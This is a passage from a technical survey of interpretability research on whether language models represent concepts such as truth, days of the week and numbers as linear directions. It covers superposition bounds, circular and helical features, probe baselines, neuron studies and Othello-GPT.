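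The evidence from large models supports the incentive better than the mechanism. In LLaMA-3-8B, two false sentences before a factual one made the correct answer 4.55 times less probable than two true sentences did. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable again. During Pythia-6.9B's training, the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding context was true rose from 0.59 at step 3,000 to 0.83 at the end. But this signal grew gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation created it. They present cancellation as one of several possible mechanisms.

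A direction that formed in this way tracks whether a statement matches the association the model has memorised, which may be false. The model uses the direction to predict how the text will continue. In the artificial language, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in training. If most of the training texts had named Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Australia Sydney" would have fallen on the true side.

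However, it carries more than the wording. The artificial texts contain no words that signal whether they are true, and only a stored association between France and Paris marks "France Rome" as false. This gives some support to the second of the five steps from a direction to a belief, and shows how the fifth could fail.

### Room for more concepts than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model probably needs to represent many more concepts than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed that networks store the extra concepts along directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which they called superposition.

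Suppose an activation has 100 entries and each of 100 features has one entry to itself. We can add a 101st feature whose vector has 0.1 in every entry. This vector has length one, and its dot product with each of the others is 0.1, so the angle between them is about 84 degrees. If one of the original features is active with strength 1, a probe along the new vector gives 0.1 although the new feature is absent. This error is called interference, and it is harmless if we count the feature as present only above 0.5. But if ten of the original features are active with strength 1, the probe gives 1, as it would if the new feature were active alone. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

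Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, calculate how few. The activation is again a sum of feature vectors aᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's strength zᵢ. Features stored linearly in this way are also linearly accessible if each has a probe vector bᵢ that recovers its strength. The reading for feature i is

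zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j

so bᵢ·aᵢ has to be close to 1 and the remaining terms have to stay small.

Feature vectors don't have to be perpendicular for probes to read the features accurately. Garg and colleagues use the features "cat" and "happy" as an example. If the vectors for these features were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) would read both perfectly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's vector. A probe can even be almost perpendicular to its own feature's vector, if the vectors are long enough. So an accurate truth probe can be a poor steering vector, as in the toy model of cities.

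The number of dimensions needed depends on the decoding method. Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active at once.

| Decoding method | Dimensions that are enough | Dimensions that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear | order of k log(m/k) | – |
| Linear probes | order of k² log m | order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) |

The non-linear result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal with few active parts from few measurements. The decoder finds the feature strengths with the smallest total size that could have produced the activation. Garg and colleagues proved the two bounds for linear probes. Doubling k, the number of features active at once, roughly doubles the number of dimensions a non-linear decoder needs but roughly quadruples the number linear probes need. Giving each probe an offset and a standard activation function barely reduces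 that number.

To show that k² log m dimensions are enough, they use random vectors with entries of +1/√d and −1/√d, and let each vector serve as its own probe. If no two vectors have a dot product above ε/k, then k active features of strength at most 1 can't shift a reading by more than ε. Their proof implies that such a set of vectors exists when

d = 4 ln(m) × k²/ε²

For a million features, with ten active at once and an error below 0.5, the formula gives 4 × 13.8 × 100/0.25, or about 22,000 dimensions, which is within the range of large models. A billion features would need only about 33,000. But with 20 features active instead of ten, a million features would need about 88,000 dimensions, and with 100 active they would need 2.2 million, more than one dimension per feature.

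These figures guarantee accuracy for every combination of active features, and typical combinations need far fewer dimensions. With random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the interference from nine other active features has a standard deviation of only about 0.07, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. So a shortage of dimensions is not a good reason to doubt that a model could have a truth direction. However, the bounds describe what a layer could hold and do not show that training produces such an arrangement.

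### The last layer and the middle layers

Jiang and colleagues' proofs, like Park and colleagues', apply only to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest directions in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues collect several examples. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and less well after that. Probes for times and places stop improving about halfway through the network. In a 28-layer model, Agarwal and colleagues got the best results for truthfulness, hallucination and four other traits at layer 15. Researchers have also found non-linear representations most often in the last layer, where the theory predicts linear ones.

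Truth may be less available in the last layer because it is a property of a whole statement, whereas Jiang and colleagues' concepts are properties of the next token. After the full stop in "Paris is in France.", many continuations are about equally likely whether or not the statement is true, so the final activation may retain little information about its truth. This is a conjecture, and Lee and colleagues list the mismatch among the field's open problems.

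*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) explains linear directions by the architecture rather than the training objective. It argues that models whose parts communicate through linear maps need linear directions that stay the same across contexts. In a transformer, every layer reads the residual stream through matrices, so this kind of argument could extend to the middle layers. It would not by itself explain why linear structure weakens towards the end of the network, because the model also reads the last activation through a matrix.

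## Concepts that do not fit on a single direction

The best-known counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis involve concepts that repeat, such as the days of the week. The days have an order but no natural beginning or end, since Sunday leads back to Monday. Arranging them in order along a straight line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, but a circle can keep them next to each other.

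### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such a circle in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. They first had to decide when two dimensions hold one feature and when they hold two, because any pair of ordinary features also fills a plane. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the possible inputs. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates splits the list into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

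- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of a place might behave like this.
- a and b are never active at the same time. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into coordinates that are either independent or never nonzero at the same time. A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are dependent under any rotation, because when the horizontal one is at its maximum, the vertical one must be zero, and both are nonzero at almost every point. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how close each feature comes.

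Engels et al. searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored each result for irreducibility. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. They found few other interpretable groups, and they don't know whether such features are rare or whether the method misses them.

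A circle is useful for arithmetic that wraps around. Suppose the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle of radius one:

| Day | Angle | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 103° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 154° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 206° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 309° | (0.62, −0.78) |

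To find the day two days after Friday, we turn Friday's position by two sevenths of a circle, or θ = 103°:

(x, y) → (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

With cos θ = −0.22 and sin θ = 0.97, rotating Friday's point (−0.90, −0.43) by θ gives (0.62, −0.78), which is Sunday. Rotating by one more day gives Monday. If the days were the numbers 0 to 6 on a line, three days after Friday would be 7, and the model would need an extra step to get back to 0 for Monday.

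Engels and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also represents days and months in circles, but it correctly answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have a circular representation without being able to calculate with it.

To test whether the two larger models use their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the activation for the starting day or month. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the circle, moved the point to the position of another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, so that only the circle carried information about the day. In early layers, this shifted the output towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as copying in the whole activation from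 a prompt about that day. They also moved the point to places inside and outside Mistral's circle, and the results suggested that the angle encodes the day.

The interventions confirm that both models read the starting day from the circle, but they don't by themselves show that the later layers carry out the rotation.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have both a size and a repeating pattern of digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. They found that all three models represent a number a through approximately nine quantities: a itself, and

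cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

For each value of T, the numbers go round a circle once every T steps. The circle for T = 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle for T = 2 tracks whether the number is even. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

Models could add numbers by adding angles. For 36 + 47, the angles on the T = 10 circle are 216° and 252°. They add up to 468°, or 108° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 3, the last digit of the answer. On the T = 100 circle, 36 hundredths of a turn plus 47 hundredths makes 83 hundredths, which gives the answer's approximate size.

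To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation for that number with the one their helix predicted for the right number. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. For comparison, they inserted the actual activation, or only its part along the nine directions in which activations vary most. The results for GPT-J were:

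| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |

The helix captures most of what the model uses to add and subtract. Ablating the helix hurt addition about as much as ablating the whole activation, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. The helix did worse than the nine main directions on multiplication and division, so the representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix misses.

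Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine the two helices using trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this step. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other two models.

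Numbers do have a direction, because the quantity a increases along a straight line. Preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would add much less accurately with this line alone because positions along it are noisy.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025) reports curved representations in a character-counting task. (A manifold is a shape such as a curve or a surface.) One possible advantage of a curve is geometric. On a straight line, no single threshold separates 40 from both 39 and 41. If the line bends, 40 can score higher than both neighbours along some direction, so one threshold can separate it from them.

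### Position as magnitude

Recurrent networks provide a different kind of counterexample. They read a sequence one token at a time and store all the information they retain in a single vector, or list of numbers. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks stored the order of the tokens in the magnitude of their vectors.

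Suppose token A has the vector (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1), and each later position makes the vector ten times smaller. The sequence A, B, A gives

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.10)

The larger entry shows that A came first. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.10), so B came next. Subtracting (0, 0.10) then leaves (0.01, 0), which is the final A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each token to get to the next.

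No linear probe can read the second token from this code. Across all eight three-token sequences, the first entry is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11 when the second token is A, and 0, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01 when it is B. In increasing order, the values alternate between two for B and two for A, so no single threshold separates the groups. The second entry is always 1.11 minus the first, so it gives the probe no further information.

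To find out which code a network used, Csordás and colleagues edited the stored list so as to change chosen tokens and checked whether the network then produced the altered sequence. They tried edits based on three different codes:

| Numbers in the stored list | A subspace for each position | A subspace for each pair of neighbours | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
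| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the networks with 64 numbers, only the magnitude edits worked, and neither linear nor ordinary non-linear probes could recover the sequence. The magnitude edits also worked in the large networks, even though those have a separate subspace for each position, so a successful edit does not by itself show that a network uses magnitudes.

The small networks would have needed about 300 distinguishable directions in only 64 dimensions to represent 30 possible tokens in nine positions. Csordás and colleagues think similar constraints could produce magnitude codes in large language models, but they did not test transformers. The code also suits only tasks that require recalling items in order.

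Recurrent networks with larger hidden states seem to return to a linear arrangement. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that adding up one vector per token gives the same sum for 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1. They propose that networks multiply each token's vector by a vector for its position and add the products. When they replaced the hidden state with a sum of this kind in recurrent networks with 256 numbers in that state, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time on average.

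### What a wider sense of "linear" saves

The circle formed by the days of the week lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so one can argue that the representation is still linear. Csordás and colleagues separate the hypothesis's claim that features are directions from its claim that each feature has only one dimension. They report that Chris Olah of Anthropic argued in 2024 that the claim about directions matters more. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this wider sense, and use "not linear" to mean only that the subspace has more than one dimension.

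The reply saves the view of an activation as a sum of separate parts, in which each part can now have several dimensions:

activation = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the list of coordinates for a feature, such as a position on the circle, and Vᵢ holds the directions of its subspace. Linear tools remain useful. Two probes, one per coordinate, can read any point on the circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix with ordinary linear regression. Individual days can even have their own directions. If we project all the days in the table onto Monday's position, Monday scores 1 and no other day scores above 0.62.

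However, the reply does not work for the strong form, which gives each concept one direction, or for Park and colleagues' subspace claim for "one day later". The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), but the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), so no single vector moves every day to the next. The reply also does not work for magnitude codes, in which every position uses the same directions.

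Lee and colleagues list circles, helices and magnitude codes together as counterexamples, but they can't all be read from a model's activations in the same way. A researcher who suspects a circle can add a second probe, while a magnitude code requires a different kind of decoder.

### Concepts spread over neurons

A concept can also be spread over many neurons, the individual units of an MLP. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result to the stream. Researchers long thought individual neurons were hard to interpret because each one mixed unrelated concepts. They usually explained this mixing by superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Many turned to sparse autoencoders instead of studying individual neurons.

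*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can respond to more than one feature without superposition. For example, with two neurons, features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) each affect both neurons, but the features are perpendicular and do not outnumber the neurons.

Several studies from 2026 argue that neurons mix unrelated concepts less than researchers had thought. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds both to a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and to the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases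 they sampled.

They interpreted the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, a method for reading the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, say that their improved version of this lens is still a single linear map at each layer. The low rate of mixing therefore applies to concepts that a linear method can find, and the lens might miss a curved concept.

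Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and found that they usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers can interpret them even though the fact is spread across many.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata published by the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixing of concepts arises when a neuron gradually takes on related ones. For instance, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Under superposition, a neuron's jobs would be unrelated, so knowing one would reveal almost nothing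 about the others.

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how weak an activation one includes and what one considers a single function. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and these responses could be considered one function or several.

In a follow-up from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) took more precise measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some had mixed roles. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in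 the Neuron Basis*, similarly found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

Even a small share of a large model's neurons can be a very large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% increase. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

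Together, these results weaken the view that concepts are scattered over neurons with unrelated functions. They do not show that each concept has its own neuron, and they do not rule out superposition in the residual stream, which most truth probes read. GPT-J has 16,384 neurons in each layer but only 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, so the vectors these neurons write cannot all be perpendicular, even if each neuron represents only one concept.

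A concept that is spread over many neurons can still lie on one direction. If 50 neurons each add 0.1 along the same direction, a probe measures a total of 5, and losing one neuron lowers this only to 4.9. Spreading makes the concept harder to probe when the neurons write along different directions.

### What a single direction misses

A probe can work perfectly on a curved concept without revealing the curve. In the table of days, Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, so a probe pointing midway between them gives each a score of 0.90 and every other day at most 0.22, which is enough to identify the weekend every time. But Monday and Friday both score 0.22, so the probe does not distinguish them, and no linear probe on this plane could separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days.

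Steering with a single vector can push a curved concept the wrong way. Adding the step from Monday to Tuesday, (−0.38, 0.78), to Thursday gives about (−1.28, 1.22). This point is well outside the circle of days, at an angle of 136°, which is between Wednesday and Thursday. The "one day later" vector has therefore moved Thursday back towards Wednesday.

Ablating a single direction can also mislead us. If we remove the direction towards Monday from every activation, only the second coordinate remains, but all seven days still have different values on it, so a model might be able to work out the day from that coordinate. If its answers didn't change, we could wrongly conclude that it had never used the circle.

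The same problem arises when a concept is spread over several directions. Shone and Dunlap describe facts as reaching the output through several paths. If a model retrieves the Eiffel Tower's location partly through neurons that write "France" and partly through others that write "Paris", a probe for one of these directions picks up only part of the stored information, and ablating that direction leaves the other path intact. Engels and colleagues guarded against such alternative paths by averaging out everything except the circle.

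A truth probe with high accuracy may capture only one dimension of a larger structure, as the weekend probe does. Some researchers have proposed that models represent truth in two dimensions. To test for this, one can fit extra dimensions, check whether they improve predictions on new statements, and intervene on the whole subspace as well as on the single direction.

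## Telling an abstract judgement from features of the text

A truth probe can score well even if the model has computed nothing about truth. Suppose the true statements in a set of comparisons tend to begin with large numbers ("Ninety is larger than thirty") and the false ones with small numbers ("Thirty is larger than ninety"). The activation at the end of a statement carries some information about its words, so a probe could sort the statements by detecting "ninety" near the beginning. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth until we know how well a predictor could score without any judgement about truth.

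### Random labels and untrained networks

Part of a probe's score can come from the probe's own learning. With enough examples, it can memorise answers word by word from activations that record little more than which word is present. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 labels such as "plural noun". Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. If "run" got label 12, it kept that label whether it was a noun or a verb. These labels follow no rule of language, so a probe can succeed on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

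| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large non-linear one can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. The large probe also tended to mislabel "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself combined two separate cues, the final "s" and the word's place in a name.

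An older check is to probe an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through layers with random weights, and a linear probe on the result identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. But selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and only 20.6 on the random one. Word identities were easier to read from the random network, and the probe there probably relied on them more. Similar accuracy on trained and untrained networks is therefore poor evidence that training added nothing.

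Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts and reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels. This probe had the worst selectivity in the study, although the result of another test in the study conflicted with that ranking. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone, since the representation may contribute to it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations instead. This measure includes the effort of learning the task as well as the final errors.

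Researchers still use control tasks, and now often design them around a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation out of a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on a LLaMA model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

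A control task with random labels would not show that the probe relies on the word "ninety". The probe might do badly on that task and so appear highly selective, because its shortcut works only with the true labels. To detect the shortcut, we have to measure how well the wording alone predicts the true labels.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg's method, published in October 2026, pairs the floor with a second reference point, the ceiling. Call the property the probe predicts T and the complete input I. The researcher also picks a restricted description of the input, O, such as a count of the words and letter sequences in a statement. The floor is the best score possible from O, and the ceiling is the best score possible from I:

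floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here E[Var(T | O)] is the variation in T that remains, on average, once we know O. If O is useless for predicting T, all the variation remains and the floor is 0. If O settles T completely, the floor is 1. The gap between the floor and the ceiling is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

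U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For categories such as true and false, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance.

One of Garg's own experiments shows why the ceiling matters. Small transformers learned to combine the results of several scientific studies, which requires working out how much to trust each one. When Garg changed the kind of data, a probe's score for the total weight of the evidence fell from 0.64 to 0.40, as if the representation had deteriorated. In this artificial setting both reference points can be calculated exactly. The floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling had dropped from 0.82 to 0.47, so the share of the headroom went from

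(0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78

to

(0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82

The new data contained less information to recover, and the model recovered about the same share of it.

The ceiling is harder to find for published probes on language models. A reader needs some geography to judge whether "Porto is in Portugal" is true, and no predictor could learn that geography from a probe's few training examples. Garg therefore sets the ceiling to 1, which makes a positive U too small if the real ceiling is lower. The floor is the best result from the predictors Garg tried. A better predictor might raise it, in which case the current floor makes U too large. The normalised scores for language models are therefore approximate.

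### Places, truth and users

Garg used this method to re-examine four well-known studies. The table covers three of them, and the fourth concerns Othello-GPT. The probes for coordinates and truth labels are for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and the user-attribute probes are for a 13-billion-parameter chat model.

| What the probe predicts | Text floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
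| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Truth: trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Truth: trained on cities, tested on negated translations | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A user's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| A user's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
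| A user's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| A user's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

The coordinates come from Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who gave LLaMA-2 place names and probed for latitude and longitude. The spelling of a name reveals a lot about where the place is, and some inputs included the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Still, the probes recovered most of what the spelling leaves open for the world and for the US, so the claim holds for both. It doesn't hold for New York City, where many names contain a borough or a street number and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.22, below the floor. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, but Garg points out that larger models might just make better use of the cues in the names. The same study also probed for dates, and the larger model recovered 86% of the headroom for books,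 films and songs, 58% for historical figures and 54% for headlines.

For truth, Garg took Marks and Tegmark's datasets. A predictor that sees only words and letter sequences is close to chance on most of them, but it scores 0.99 on statements that one number is larger than another and 0.97 on statements that one is smaller. A probe that both learns and is tested on those comparisons can therefore show almost nothing. Transfer to another subject is a much better test, because a cue such as "ninety" is no help with Spanish vocabulary. Trained on both kinds of comparison and tested on statements about what Spanish words mean, the text predictor fell to 0.49, while the probe reached 0.97:

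(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

This is good evidence that the probe detects more than wording. But the headroom includes everything a model has learned in training, so a stored association between "gato" and "cat" would count towards it as much as a judgement that the statement is true.

Some transfers look worse. When Garg trained the text predictor on "larger than" statements only and tested it on "smaller than" statements, it got every answer wrong, since a cue for "true" in the first set is a cue for "false" in the second. The published probe for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07 on this test, and the one for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55. When trained on statements about cities and tested on the same statements with "not", the text predictor scored 0.35, the probe for the smaller model 0.75, and the probe for the larger model 0.37. Garg does not compute a normalised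 score in these cases, because a floor far below chance means the cues have reversed.

The user attributes come from Chen and colleagues (2024), who argued that a chat model builds an internal picture of the person it is talking to. Their probes were very accurate, but so was a simple classifier that saw only the text, because two language models had written the conversations while playing users of a given age, gender, education or status, and the text revealed these attributes. Part of the cue was the writing style of the model that played the user, so a text classifier trained on one model's conversations scored only 0.76 to 0.90 on the other's. Garg says that the chat model may well represent its users, but that these conversations cannot show whether it does. Because the text classifier left so little room for improvement, the normalised scores in the last four rows are unstable, and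 the raw scores are a better guide.

Other studies compared probes with text baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B to identify which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probes got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36–39% for the text classifiers. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would decide to intervene. Before the model had written its reasoning, the probes did only slightly better than a classifier that read the text. Afterwards they did much better than that classifier, though one that also read the written reasoning might have closed some of the gap.

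Outperforming a text classifier does not show which abstract property a probe detects. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to recognise unsafe requests. On one benchmark, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, and the best text classifier reached 0.728. On requests written by other people, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier to 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes for the base models would have blocked about a third of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. The probes seem to detect how harmful a request appears, which depends on more than its vocabulary but is not the same as whether it is harmful.

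### Othello-GPT

The fourth study in Garg's re-analysis concerns a model whose "world", the game of Othello, is small enough for researchers to know completely. Two players start with two black and two white discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all the trapped discs then change colour. A filled square stays filled, but its disc may change colour many times.

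Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorised games don't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

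Knowing where the discs are helps in predicting legal moves. Li and colleagues probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, only slightly better than the 27% or so they got on an untrained network. Non-linear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. A non-linear probe might have worked out the board by itself from a record of the moves, but it could not do so on the untrained network.

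Li and colleagues then tested whether the model used the information the probes had found. They chose a square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in several successive layers until the non-linear probe classified the square as black. If the model relied on this information, its predictions should have matched the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against those moves, the edits reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

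Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong property. Using the labels "mine" and "yours", from the current player's point of view, raised their accuracy from about 75% to over 99%.

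A simplified example shows how the choice of labels can make such a difference. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and another is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's.

| Turn | Disc | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black (mine) | (1, 1) |
| Black | White (yours) | (−1, 1) |
| White | Black (yours) | (−1, −1) |
| White | White (mine) | (1, −1) |

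The first number alone separates "mine" from "yours". But no straight line separates black from white, because the black discs are at two opposite corners of a square and the white discs are at the other two. A non-linear probe can separate them by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" also suits the task, because the same rules for a legal move then apply to both players.

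The real linear probes for black and white nevertheless got about three quarters of the squares right. Garg explains this with a series of text floors. A predictor that knows only the move number and the square's position scores 0.62. Adding the most recent moves brings it to 0.66, and adding who placed each disc, and when, brings it to 0.80. This last predictor sees the board as it would look if discs never flipped, so the headroom above it is exactly what the flips contribute. In Othello the moves determine the board, so a ceiling of 1 is correct. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 0.74:

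(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

Even when the score is negative, the activations may contain something new, because they may also have lost some of the simple information. Garg checked this by giving a single linear probe both the activations and the record of who placed each disc. It scored 0.767, compared with 0.768 for the record alone, so the activations added nothing that a linear probe could use. A non-linear probe for black and white recovered 45% of the headroom, and a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered 92%. The claim that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board therefore passes this test, but the score depends on probing for the right property.

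Nanda and colleagues also found a much simpler way to edit the board, which was to add a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations at each layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same linear board in a single-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) reported that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board's layout from Othello games.

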